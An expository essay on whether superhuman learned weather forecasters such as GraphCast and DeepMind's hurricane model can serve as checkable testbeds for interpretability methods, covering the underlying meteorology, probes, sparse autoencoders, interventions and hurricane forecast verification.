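# Superhuman weather forecasters as a test of whether AI systems can be understood

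## How learned forecasters work and what it means to interpret them

Forecasting the weather by computer means calculating a future state of the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. Meteorologists made the first such forecasts in 1950, and for about seventy years the programs that forecast well were physics-based models. These divide the atmosphere into a grid and step the equations of fluid motion and heat forward in time, a method known as numerical weather prediction. Since about 2022, learned forecasters have matched these models and, on many measures, outperformed them. A learned forecaster is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere, without the equations of motion written into it. Its developers start with arbitrary values for the network's millions of numbers and adjust them until the output resembles what the weather did next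 in about forty years of records.

Nobody can tell by looking at those numbers how the network produces its forecast, and the same is true of language models and most other capable AI systems. Interpretability research tries to work this out. Someone who claims to have found a language model's internal representation of honesty, for example, has no equation for honesty to check the claim against. In the atmosphere, instruments measure the quantities, and physicists have relied for more than a century on equations that relate them. Weather might therefore be a rare case where researchers can check whether a claim about a network's inner workings is right. But the networks might produce their forecasts in some other way, and then knowing the equations would help much less than it seems to. Deciding between these possibilities requires a little meteorology, a close look at one network, and some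 care about what "understanding" a network would mean.

### The equations and two balances

*The governing systems of equations* (Warner, 2010) lists the equations that most forecasting models share. The momentum equations apply Newton's second law to air on a rotating sphere, describing how forces change the wind. An energy equation accounts for what heats and cools the air. A continuity equation states that the flow can move mass but cannot create or destroy it, and a similar equation tracks water vapour. The ideal gas law relates pressure, density and temperature. Nobody can solve these equations with pen and paper, so forecasters approximate the solution numerically.

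For checking a forecast, two by-products of the equations are handier than the full set. Over most of the atmosphere, most of the time, a pair of large forces nearly cancel. In the vertical the pair is gravity and the upward push of pressure, and their cancelling gives hydrostatic balance:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

Here p is pressure, z is height, ρ is the density of the air and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Pressure falls with height at the rate needed to hold up the weight of the air. Combined with the gas law, this means that the warmer the air between two pressure levels, the further apart they are. If the air between the 1,000 and 500 hectopascal levels averages 0 °C, the layer is about 5.5 km thick, and each extra degree adds about 20 m. A learned forecaster produces temperatures and the heights of pressure levels as separate outputs, so anyone can check whether the two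 agree.

In the horizontal, the push from high pressure towards low nearly cancels the Coriolis force, the apparent sideways force on moving air that comes from the Earth's rotation. This is geostrophic balance:

f v = g ∂Z/∂x and f u = −g ∂Z/∂y

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds, x and y are distances east and north, and Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure. The Coriolis parameter f depends only on latitude and is about 0.0001 per second at mid-latitudes. If the 500 hectopascal surface drops by 100 m over 1,000 km, its slope is 0.0001. Multiplying the slope by g gives 0.00098 m/s², and dividing that by f gives a wind of about 10 m/s. The wind blows along the height contours instead of down the slope, with the lower heights on its left in the northern hemisphere.

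Both are approximations. For a 10 m/s wind in a weather system 1,000 km across, the acceleration that geostrophic balance leaves out is about a tenth of the Coriolis term, which is tolerable. The balance fails near the equator, where f goes to zero, and in tight storms. For example, 50 km from the centre of a hurricane at 20° latitude, with a wind of 50 m/s, the centrifugal term is about twenty times the Coriolis term. Meteorologists use gradient wind balance in such storms, g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v, where r is the distance from the storm's centre and v is now the wind blowing around it.

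None of these balances describes how the atmosphere changes over time, so a weather map can satisfy all of them and still be wrong for the day it forecasts. Checking them tests only physical consistency, which is the agreement of a forecast with known constraints such as force balance or conservation of mass. It does not test dynamical fidelity, which is the agreement between how a model carries one state into the next and how the real atmosphere does so.

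### How a physics-based model steps forward

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based model that developers of learned forecasters most often measure themselves against. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives its equations in full, and the one for temperature shows the general pattern. In words:

change in temperature at a point = heat carried in by the wind + warming or cooling as the air sinks or rises + unresolved processes + a smoothing term

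If the air gets colder by 5 degrees for every 1,000 km upwind of a place and the wind blows at 10 m/s, the wind alone cools that place by about 0.18 degrees an hour, or roughly 1 degree in six hours. The program calculates all the terms at every grid point, adds the resulting change over a short interval to the current values, and repeats the process from the new values. It takes many of these steps to forecast a day. To take longer steps, ECMWF traces the air arriving at each point back to where it was when the step began.

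ECMWF's equation-based model calculates vertical velocity from the horizontal winds rather than stepping it forward separately. It adds up how much air flows into or out of each column, and conservation of mass then determines the vertical velocity. Most learned forecasters output vertical velocity alongside the horizontal winds, and nothing in their design forces the two to be consistent.

The third term on the right is the difficult one because it covers processes too small for the grid to resolve. A thundercloud may be a few kilometres wide, while the cells of a global grid are commonly nine to thirty kilometres across. The model cannot leave the cloud out, because condensation inside it heats the air and its updraughts carry moisture upward. Turbulence near the ground, the formation of droplets and ice, and the passage of radiation through broken cloud pose the same problem. For all of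 these processes, modellers write formulas that estimate the net effect on a cell from its average temperature, humidity and wind. Many different arrangements of cloud share the same averages, so no such formula can be exact, and modellers set the constants partly by tuning. The claim that the equations of the atmosphere are known therefore needs qualifying for this term.

Even a perfect formula would not make forecasts perfect, because small errors in the starting state grow. The wind carries heat, moisture and its own momentum. If a model starts a storm 50 km out of place, the storm blows on the wrong air, which arrives in the wrong place the next day and changes the pressure there, causing further errors. An error that doubled every two days would be thirty-two times as large after ten days. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states,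 and use the spread between them to judge how far to trust the result.

### Where the training data come from

Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites sample the atmosphere unevenly, but a neural network that predicts weather for the whole globe needs past values everywhere. It usually gets them from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather over recent decades. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) defines as an estimate of past atmospheric states that combines a model with historical observations. ECMWF's physics-based model makes a short forecast, the system adjusts it towards the observations, and the next short forecast starts from the corrected state. Where observations are sparse, the estimate comes mostly from the model.

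The "past weather" on which a learned forecaster trains is partly the output of a physics-based model. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) notes that the model underneath ERA5 enforces hydrostatic balance directly, and that adjusting its output towards observations then disturbs the balance slightly, by roughly 0.1 degrees at the 500 hectopascal level. A network that outputs nearly balanced fields may just have learned a regularity that ECMWF's programmers put into the training data, so its output is weaker evidence that it learned how air behaves.

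A network trained on ERA5 can also learn ERA5's errors. For the seven intense tropical cyclones that Gu and Last studied, ERA5's lowest central pressures are more than 40 hectopascals higher than the best measurements, because its grid is too coarse to resolve the core of such a storm. A learned forecaster that reproduced ERA5 exactly would therefore greatly underestimate the strength of these storms.

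Learned forecasters still depend on physics-based modelling after training. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually start each new forecast from a state prepared by a physics-based system, and that they score the results against reanalysis. Some groups now try to forecast directly from raw observations, though the observational products they use still incorporate physical modelling.

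### GraphCast from input to forecast

Researchers have studied the internals of Google DeepMind's GraphCast more than those of any other learned forecaster. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes a network that takes under a minute to forecast hundreds of variables across the globe for the next ten days.

The input is two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, which give the network the recent trend as well as the present values. Each state covers a quarter-degree grid of a little over a million points. Each point has six quantities (height of the pressure level, temperature, humidity and three components of wind) on each of 37 pressure levels, plus five quantities at the surface, for a total of 227 numbers. The network also receives fixed or calculable information such as terrain height, a map of land and sea, the time, and the incoming sunlight.

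An encoder then moves all this onto a different set of points. As MacMillan and Ouellette describe, the designers started with an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, and divided each face into four smaller triangles. Six rounds of this division covered the sphere with 40,962 nodes about 110 km apart. At each node the encoder writes 512 numbers. A node covers about 25 grid points on average, which hold more than 5,000 numbers in each of the two input states, so the encoder has to compress. Whatever the network retains about temperature is spread over many of the 512 numbers, and no single one of them is the temperature or the wind.

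The forecasting proper happens in 16 rounds of message passing. Lines, or edges, join each node to its neighbours, and in every round a small network computes a message along each edge from the numbers at its two ends and those stored on the edge itself. Each node adds up its incoming messages, and another small network turns the sum into a correction:

new numbers at a node = old numbers + correction(old numbers, sum of incoming messages)

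The designers kept the edges from every stage of the subdivision, 327,660 in total. Most nodes are therefore directly connected only to places a few hundred kilometres away or less, while the twelve corners of the original icosahedron have connections about 7,000 km long. These differences between nodes have nothing to do with the weather, which makes it harder to interpret what happens inside the network.

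After the sixteenth round, a decoder converts the result into a change at each point on the quarter-degree grid. GraphCast adds this change to the current state to get the state six hours later. It then uses the new state as input for the next step, and forty steps produce a ten-day forecast.

Nothing along this path corresponds line by line to the equations of motion, and the network covers in one pass a stretch of time that a physics-based model covers in many short steps. Training sets the network's 36.7 million adjustable numbers by rewarding small squared differences from ERA5. If a storm could equally well end up in either of two places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error shows a weak storm in both. Beucler and colleagues explain the smoothness of many learned forecasts this way.

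Other learned forecasters use different designs. Huawei's Pangu-Weather replaces the mesh with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, adapted to the geometry of the Earth. Microsoft's Aurora also uses transformer blocks. It has 48 of them, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers in total, and predicts the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. Generative ensemble models sample possible futures instead of averaging over them. GenCast refines random noise into a plausible next state over many passes, while FGN and AIFS-CRPS take a random input along with the weather and produce a sample in one pass.

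In both GraphCast and Aurora, each block of processing adds its output to the model's internal state, and interpretability researchers make heavy use of this design. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, write it as Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ + Fᵢ(Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the internal state after i blocks and Fᵢ(Xᵢ) is what the next block adds. Researchers can therefore stop the process partway and examine what the state contains.

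### Three kinds of claim

"The network understands hurricanes" could mean several things, and the disagreements over learned forecasters are hard to follow without separating these meanings. One example involves vorticity, the local spin of the air, which is strong near the centre of a hurricane.

A representation claim is that one can read the vorticity near a node from the 512 numbers there. A use claim is that the forecast also depends on the pattern in those numbers that represents vorticity, so changing the pattern changes the predicted storm. An algorithm claim describes the procedure the network uses to get from the present storm to the later one, in enough detail to predict what the network will do with a new input.

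Evidence for a representation claim can be very easy to find. Vorticity is a simple sum and difference of neighbouring winds, which are in the input, so any encoder that keeps the winds more or less intact also keeps the vorticity, whether or not a later block uses it. Use claims need an experiment, and they still don't establish what procedure the network follows. If a storm deepens when a researcher strengthens the vorticity pattern, the network may be doing something like solving the equations of motion, or it may equally be matching the storm to the many similar storms in ERA5 and reproducing what they did.

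Beylich and colleagues broadly describe three main explanations of how the whole network works: the models interpolate statistically between situations in the training data, implicitly solve the known equations, or encode physics in some new form that might teach meteorologists something. These explanations only outline an algorithm, and a usable claim would have to specify its steps. For instance, someone might propose that certain rounds of message passing compute the slope of a pressure surface and a later round divides it by the Coriolis parameter. The same slope should then produce a wind about 1.7 times as strong at 30° latitude as at 60°, and a researcher could check for this difference both inside the network and in its output.

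### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether a quantity can be read from a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. MacMillan and Ouellette looked for tropical cyclones in GraphCast with one of the simplest possible probes: p = σ(az + b), where z is a single activation at a node, a and b are fitted constants, and σ converts the result into the probability that a cyclone is present. They chose a simple probe because an elaborate one could compute the answer itself, which would then be wrongly attributed to the network. About 10,000 nodes lie outside a cyclone for every one inside, so a probe that always predicted "no cyclone" would be right 99.99% of the time. They therefore weighted the two groups equally in fitting.

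Probes can support claims about what a network represents, but they share the weakness of those claims. In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) trained linear classifiers to recover the boundary between land and sea, extreme temperatures and atmospheric instability from the output of Aurora's encoder. Aurora receives a map of land and sea as input, so recovering the coastline mostly shows that the encoder kept that information. Instability is a more interesting target because it is not a direct input and has to be derived from temperature and humidity at several heights.

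With a probe, the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) gives the formula for GraphCast:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

The 512 numbers at a node make up h, and b is a constant offset. Each d is a direction in the space of those 512 numbers, and its coefficient z measures how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the directions to bring the sum as close as possible to the real h, while allowing at most 32 of the 4,096 coefficients to be nonzero at any node. A feature is one of these directions together with the claim that it represents something, such as a cyclone.

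The rule makes sense if the network stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Each of the 512 numbers then contributes to many unrelated concepts and means little alone, but only a few concepts apply at any given place and time, so a short sum can pick them out. This assumes that concepts are directions and that the network adds them together, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Work on language models supports this hypothesis. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) questions how well it fits the atmosphere, where phenomena have thresholds and saturate, and where the threshold may shift with the weather regime. The GraphCast work also covers only the numbers at the nodes, and MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that a fuller account would include those on the edges.

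The autoencoder produces numbered directions, which a person names by comparing the places where each feature is active with weather maps. Gu and Last averaged eight ERA5 quantities, each measured against its normal value, over the places and times where a feature was active. They labeled a feature "ascent" if it tended to be active where air was rising unusually fast. They caution that the label reflects a statistical association and does not mean the feature estimates how fast the air is rising.

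Researchers test claims about what a network uses with interventions, in which they change an activation inside the network and observe how the forecast changes. MacMillan and Ouellette run GraphCast as far as the eighth round of message passing, then split the activations at each node into the part that the autoencoder reproduces and the part that it misses. They multiply one feature's coefficient by 1 + γ, add the missed part back unchanged, and let GraphCast finish. The edit therefore only adds γ·z·d to the node, where z is the feature's coefficient and d is its direction. They repeat this at every six-hour step and compare the result with an unedited forecast from the same starting state.

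Almost any disturbance might weaken a storm, so the comparison needs controls. Gu and Last scaled only the part of a feature's activity that exceeded its normal storm-free level, and they used two controls. First, they pushed the activations by the same amount in random directions to test whether the direction of the push matters or only its size. Because random directions can push the network into internal states it never otherwise reaches, they also edited other real features that are active about as often as the target but are unrelated to the storm.

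A claim that a model uses a feature is useful if it survives such controls, but the feature's label can still be misleading. A feature with a good physical label may improve a forecast without doing what the label suggests. Gu and Last report that one feature is tied to GraphCast's mesh and has no weather label, yet removing it noticeably worsened the global forecast.

There is no standard tool for algorithm claims. Researchers working on language models trace how features in one layer drive features in the next, and MacMillan and Ouellette offer their cyclone feature as a possible first piece of such a chain in GraphCast. Beylich and colleagues instead decode the internal state after each block into an ordinary weather map, using a fitted linear adjustment so that the network's own decoder can handle it. This gives a sequence of partial forecasts in physical units. The sequence shows the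 order in which the forecast takes shape, which any proposed algorithm would have to reproduce.

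## How far the learned forecasters exceed physics-based models and human experts

Interpreting a learned forecaster is most worthwhile if the forecaster can do something that meteorologists cannot already do by other means. Whether these networks are "superhuman" depends on what they are compared with. The best single physics-based model is the easiest to beat. A blend is harder to beat because it combines several models, and the better blends also correct each model's systematic errors. A third comparison is with the official forecast, which human specialists write after studying both the models and the blends.

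Hurricanes allow all of these comparisons because the specialists publish numerical forecasts. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind for up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct each storm's actual path and strength, called the best track, and score every forecast against it. The track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and the intensity error is the difference in maximum wind speed.

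### The 2025 hurricane season

Google DeepMind began publishing hurricane forecasts in June 2025. It used FGN to produce an ensemble of 50 forecasts, and the Center scored their average. Late in the season, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, compared DeepMind's model with the GFS, the main American physics-based model, over 13 Atlantic storms. Jacobs (2025) reports his preliminary results in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*. DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed by an average of 165 nautical miles (about 300 km), and those of the GFS by 360.

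The Center published its own figures the following March. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, put the two errors at 173 and 362 nautical miles, so McNoldy's numbers held up well. But the Center also scored the European physics-based model, which his comparison left out, and these are its average track errors in nautical miles:

| | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | East Pacific, 2 days | East Pacific, 3 days | East Pacific, 5 days |
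|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA (a blend) | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| European model | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| American GFS | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Simple baseline | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 149.0 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
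| Number of forecasts | 135 | 103 | 59 | 116 | 87 | 49 |

DeepMind's two-to-one margin over the GFS is mostly due to the GFS's poor performance, which had the largest five-day error of any model in the Center's Atlantic comparison. The European model virtually tied with DeepMind at that range. McNoldy also compared the average of many DeepMind forecasts with a single GFS forecast. Averaging by itself reduces error a good deal, and the average of the GFS's own ensemble missed by only 192 nautical miles.

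In the Atlantic, DeepMind had a clear lead only at shorter ranges. At three days its error was 35% smaller than the European model's, 24% smaller than the blend's and 18% smaller than the official forecast's. Cangialosi and colleagues write that it "slightly outperformed" the official forecast, which seems too modest for an 18% difference. At five days the official forecast and the blend were both slightly more accurate than DeepMind, but only 59 forecasts ran that long, and consecutive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors, so a difference of 5 or 10 miles may be luck. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's lead grew at longer ranges, and at five days its error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's.

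The results were closer for wind speed. In the Atlantic, DeepMind and the official forecast both had an average three-day intensity error of 14.6 knots. The best regional hurricane model, a physics-based program that covers a limited area in fine detail, had an error of 16.2 knots. In the eastern Pacific, the regional models were still more accurate at long range. At five days, the best of them had an average error of 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 for DeepMind.

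The Center's comparison is fair in that it scores every model on the same set of forecasts. It also uses only model output that the specialists could have had by their deadline. Most global models finish after that deadline, so the Center takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's latest observed position. This puts late models at a slight disadvantage to the specialists. The comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

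### Specialists who have seen the model's forecast

The official forecast no longer shows what people can do without AI models, because the Center's staff began using them in late June 2025, as operations chief Dan Brown says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Later that season, DeepMind's model influenced the forecast for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica at Category 5, the top of the scale. Freedman writes in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the model made the specialists unusually confident, about three days before landfall, that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. They predicted Category 5 when Melissa first became a Category 1 hurricane. The Center had never before made such a forecast at that stage.

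The specialists at the National Hurricane Center can see the model's forecast before issuing their own, so when the official forecast ties with the model, nobody can say how they would have done alone. When the official forecast is less accurate, they had a better forecast available and departed from it. Some of these departures are deliberate, because a model's forecast can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and an evacuation can't be reversed that often. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for a forecast that changes gradually. The average track error includes the lost accuracy but not the benefit of a steadier forecast.

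A cleaner comparison is with the official forecasts of 2020 to 2024, before the Center used AI models in its operations. Those years had different storms, so the errors need adjusting for difficulty. The Center does this with a measure of skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical forecast based on the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. It does badly when storms behave unusually. For three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, DeepMind's skill was 100 × (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5, or 77%, while the specialists averaged 70% over the previous five years. At five days, DeepMind's skill was 60% and the specialists' average was 57%. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's skill was 80% at three days and 78% at five, while the specialists had averaged about 68% at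 both.

The adjustment is imperfect. In the Center's analysis of 1990 to 2009, the baseline's errors explained 40% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at three days and 23% at five. The specialists also had different observations and physics-based models in each period. Still, an improvement of seven to twelve points at three days in both oceans is hard to attribute to easy storms.

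In this field, "superhuman" therefore means only that a network's average error over a season is smaller than the specialists' for a particular quantity and forecast range. A network can meet this standard without being able to replace the specialists, and it may have learned with their help. DeepMind trained its model partly on a historical archive of nearly 5,000 storms that human experts had curated, and developed the model in partnership with the Center.

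### The extra day of warning

DeepMind makes a broader claim for its model in a paper published in *Nature* in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the post that announced the paper, reports that in tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind reports this gain of about a day for a storm's track, its intensity and the extent of its winds, and compares it to a decade of ordinary progress. The benchmark was the European model's ensemble for track and HWRF, an American regional hurricane model, for intensity.

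The Center's figures allow a rough check using a season that DeepMind forecast in real time. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's three-day track error was 66.5 nautical miles and the European model's two-day error was 65.2, so DeepMind's advantage was almost exactly the extra day. The European figure comes from a single run, not from the ensemble. In the eastern Pacific, the advantage was more than a day. But in the Atlantic it shrank to about fifteen hours for four-day forecasts and nearly vanished for five-day ones.

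The extra day is also a lead over other models, not over the official forecast. Interpolation between the Center's figures puts DeepMind's three-day Atlantic track forecast in 2025 about level in accuracy with the official forecast at 63 hours. That is a gain of nine hours over specialists who could already see DeepMind's output. For intensity, DeepMind had the extra day over the best regional models in the Atlantic but not in the eastern Pacific, where one regional model beat it at three days.

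Several people who evaluate the model also co-wrote the paper, including Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center whose season tallies appear in many of the news reports. This overlap matters less for track error, a distance that others can recompute, than it would for a judgement of overall usefulness.

### The 2026 season

Franklin's tally for 2026 runs to 6 September and covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model, and that its advantage over the official forecast reached 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

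These figures come mostly from the Pacific. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* describes the most active season on record in the central and eastern Pacific. The Atlantic produced ten named storms and only one hurricane, which came after Franklin's cut-off. DeepMind's long-range lead in 2025 was also in the Pacific, so the 30% is little evidence that DeepMind's five-day forecasts have improved in the Atlantic, where they were no better than the specialists' the year before.

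Blends are also becoming less independent of DeepMind's model. Brown says the Center added the model to some of its blends in 2026, so a blend that beats the model may do so partly by using its forecasts.

DeepMind's model had by far the lowest average track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the western Hawaiian islands in September, but its forecasts were awkward to use. They jumped around erratically before settling on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved east in small steps. Franklin thought the specialists had found the correct track sooner.

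The Atlantic's one hurricane was Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. According to The Straits Times, the model also indicated a possible tropical cyclone a week before Isaias formed. But its intensity forecasts were worse than the Center's blended forecast. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, warns against judging any model by a single storm. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he praises the AI models' forecasts of Melissa but says traditional models did better on other storms.

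### A learned forecaster with no skill at intensity

Not all learned forecasters match DeepMind's results. ECMWF's network, AIFS, also predicted storms' paths more accurately than the human specialists' official forecast in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls it "a total flop" on intensity. Its intensity forecasts were no more accurate than forecasts based on past averages.

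Part of the reason is how developers train the network. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of ECMWF's model that differ in their final stage of training. One version was trained on rollouts, which are forecasts several steps long, with a penalty for the accumulated error. This improved its forecasts of storm tracks, but it greatly underestimated the strength of storms. Another version, which had the extra training without rollouts, kept most of the improvement in track and predicted intensity about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, or better beyond 36 hours.

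*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a simpler remedy that ECMWF has since developed, a second network that learns the errors AIFS tends to make. It takes the forecast track and intensity, along with the winds, temperatures and humidity that AIFS predicts around the storm, and outputs a correction. On 2025 storms that ECMWF had kept out of training, the corrected forecasts were comparable to those of the leading models. Local 10 reports that the correction reduced intensity error by a factor of three. The uncorrected forecast evidently contained much of the information needed to work out a storm's strength, even though its wind speeds were far too low.

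### Record-breaking weather

Storm seasons mostly test a network on weather that resembles its training data. Record-breaking weather is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues looked at cases where the weather exceeded the highest value in a historical archive, and found that numerical models forecast them better than AI models did (*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). The result fits the smoothing that training on squared errors tends to produce.

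*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) argues against scoring models only on occasions when an extreme occurred. A model that predicted record heat every day would score well on the record days, because its false alarms on other days would not count. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Such scoring favours whichever model predicts extremes more often, whether or not it predicts them at the right times.

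Their alternative has two steps. First they take all of a model's forecasts for a given place and range and convert each into a probability distribution, using what actually happened after similar forecasts. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must not give a lower distribution. Then they score the distribution above a chosen threshold t:

score = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than z, and y is the actual outcome. The bracket equals 1 if y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Because the average covers every day, a model worsens its score when it puts probability on extremes that don't happen.

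They applied this to forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, a Chinese network called FuXi, and ECMWF's physics-based model. The variables were temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall. The learned forecasters did better in most settings, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, and the ranking hardly changed even when the thresholds were set at record-breaking levels.

Zhang and colleagues could still be right. Biegert and colleagues measure how much information about extremes a forecast contains, while a direct comparison measures how close its numbers come to the actual values. Suppose a network predicts 36 °C every time the temperature is going to reach 40 °C, and never otherwise. Its raw forecast is four degrees too low on every 40-degree day, but after the conversion 36 °C counts as 40 °C and the network gets full credit. A learned forecaster could therefore win on the first measure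 and lose on the second, much as AIFS did with hurricane winds. The second measure matters to anyone who uses the raw forecast without converting it.

The test also has limits. Biegert and colleagues fit the conversion to the same 702 forecasts per location that they score, and few of those can involve record-breaking weather. Their 1.5-degree grid, about 170 km at the equator, is too coarse to show the core of a hurricane.

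Neither approach covers "gray swan" cyclones, which are physically possible storms stronger than any in the training data. The recent hurricane seasons don't test the forecasters on such storms either. Melissa was exceptional, but the Atlantic had more Category 5 hurricanes in 2005 than in 2025. Polo, the strongest eastern Pacific storm of 2026, had a central pressure of 892 hectopascals, but Hurricane Patricia had already reached a lower 872 in 2015.

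### What forecasters and developers cannot explain

The specialists now rely on a model, but Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, told KJZZ that forecasters don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. McNoldy said in the same report that this makes him and his colleagues a little uncomfortable. Hogsett says research is under way to help forecasters understand why a model produced its answer, and he expects a more complete understanding in a few years.

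Some of them do offer an explanation. Franklin told Freedman that the model looks for patterns in past data and is "not tied to physics". Lowry likewise says that AI models do not use the governing equations. These statements accurately describe how developers build the models, but they are only guesses about what the trained network computes, and forecast errors alone can't test them.

DeepMind's model predicts hurricane intensity well from data at 28 km, which Google DeepMind describes as a hundred times coarser than traditional models. A smaller version also performs well at 111 km, a spacing wider than the eye of most hurricanes. Meteorologists had long thought that predicting intensity required very high resolution, because the processes that set a hurricane's strength take place on small scales around its core. The developers write that how the models predict intensity from such coarse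 data "remains an open research question" and ask other researchers to help answer it. They have released the code and trained weights, so outsiders can now study the internals of the hurricane model, as they already do with GraphCast and Aurora.

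## The case that known physics makes interpretations checkable

Outsiders who study the hurricane model's internals will need a way to tell true claims about how it works from merely plausible ones. Eric Ho thinks this is easier in the sciences than elsewhere. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting neural networks, he calls scientific models "an excellent testbed for new interpretability methods" because their training data usually come from the physical world, which provides "ground truth we can benchmark against". He adds that a model with narrowly superhuman abilities must have fairly sophisticated internal representations, which makes it a demanding test of a method. Ho's example is a genomics model and he doesn't mention weather, but the atmosphere has governing equations, which genomes lack.

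For learned forecasters, the full argument goes like this:

1. Learned forecasters predict some things better than human specialists and the best physics-based models, so a method that explains them has explained something capable.
2. Several of them are small and open enough for outsiders to take apart.
3. Researchers can compare many claims about their inner workings with knowledge obtained without the network, from observations, equations and physics-based models.
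4. A method of interpretation earns trust by passing tests that it could have failed.

Learned forecasters are therefore a good test of whether interpretability methods accurately explain capable networks. If a method fails here, nobody should rely on it for a system where its failures would go unnoticed.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of slightly different networks. DeepMind's newer model holds the hurricane records, while most of the work on internals concerns GraphCast, which systematically underestimates how fast hurricanes strengthen, as Gu and Last note. GraphCast is still a fair test case for global weather because it was one of the first networks to surpass ECMWF's main high-resolution forecast. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) call this a major milestone.

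GraphCast is also small. Large language models commonly have thousands of times as many adjustable numbers, and the developers of the strongest ones keep them private. Another network, ArchesWeather, took five days to train on a single graphics processor, according to Beylich and colleagues, so a university group could retrain it several times to see whether a finding recurs. GraphCast is still complex, though. Tempest and colleagues count nearly 84 million internal values in one six-hour forecast step of its reduced version.

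MacMillan and Ouellette studied GraphCast's internals for two reasons. First, they wanted to know whether to trust such models, so they asked whether the models encode physical laws and work reliably beyond their training data. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability*, a 2025 study of two other atmospheric networks, describes the same aim as "getting the right answers for the right reasons". Second, they hoped to make discoveries. Small interpretable models give scientists insight but forecast badly, and large networks do the reverse, so an interpreted GraphCast might offer both and even reveal "truly novel physical pathways". Physicists can use known physics to judge whether to trust a network, but they can't readily use it to judge a pathway they have never seen. They would have to work out what the pathway implies for the real atmosphere and check that against observations.

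### Language models and toy networks

Researchers usually label a language model's features using two other language models. One reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The other uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. *C²R* (2026), a paper on improving sparse autoencoders, used 15 passages for each stage. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models tested each other's descriptions, including on hard cases where a similar feature was active but the target was not.

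This is a real test because a bad description will predict badly, but it only measures whether a reader can guess which texts activate the feature. *C²R* reports that its judge model matched human judges 97.3% of the time, so the two kinds of reader usually agree about the same text. If the label is "deception", both might agree on which passages seem deceptive while the feature responds to something else that tends to accompany deception.

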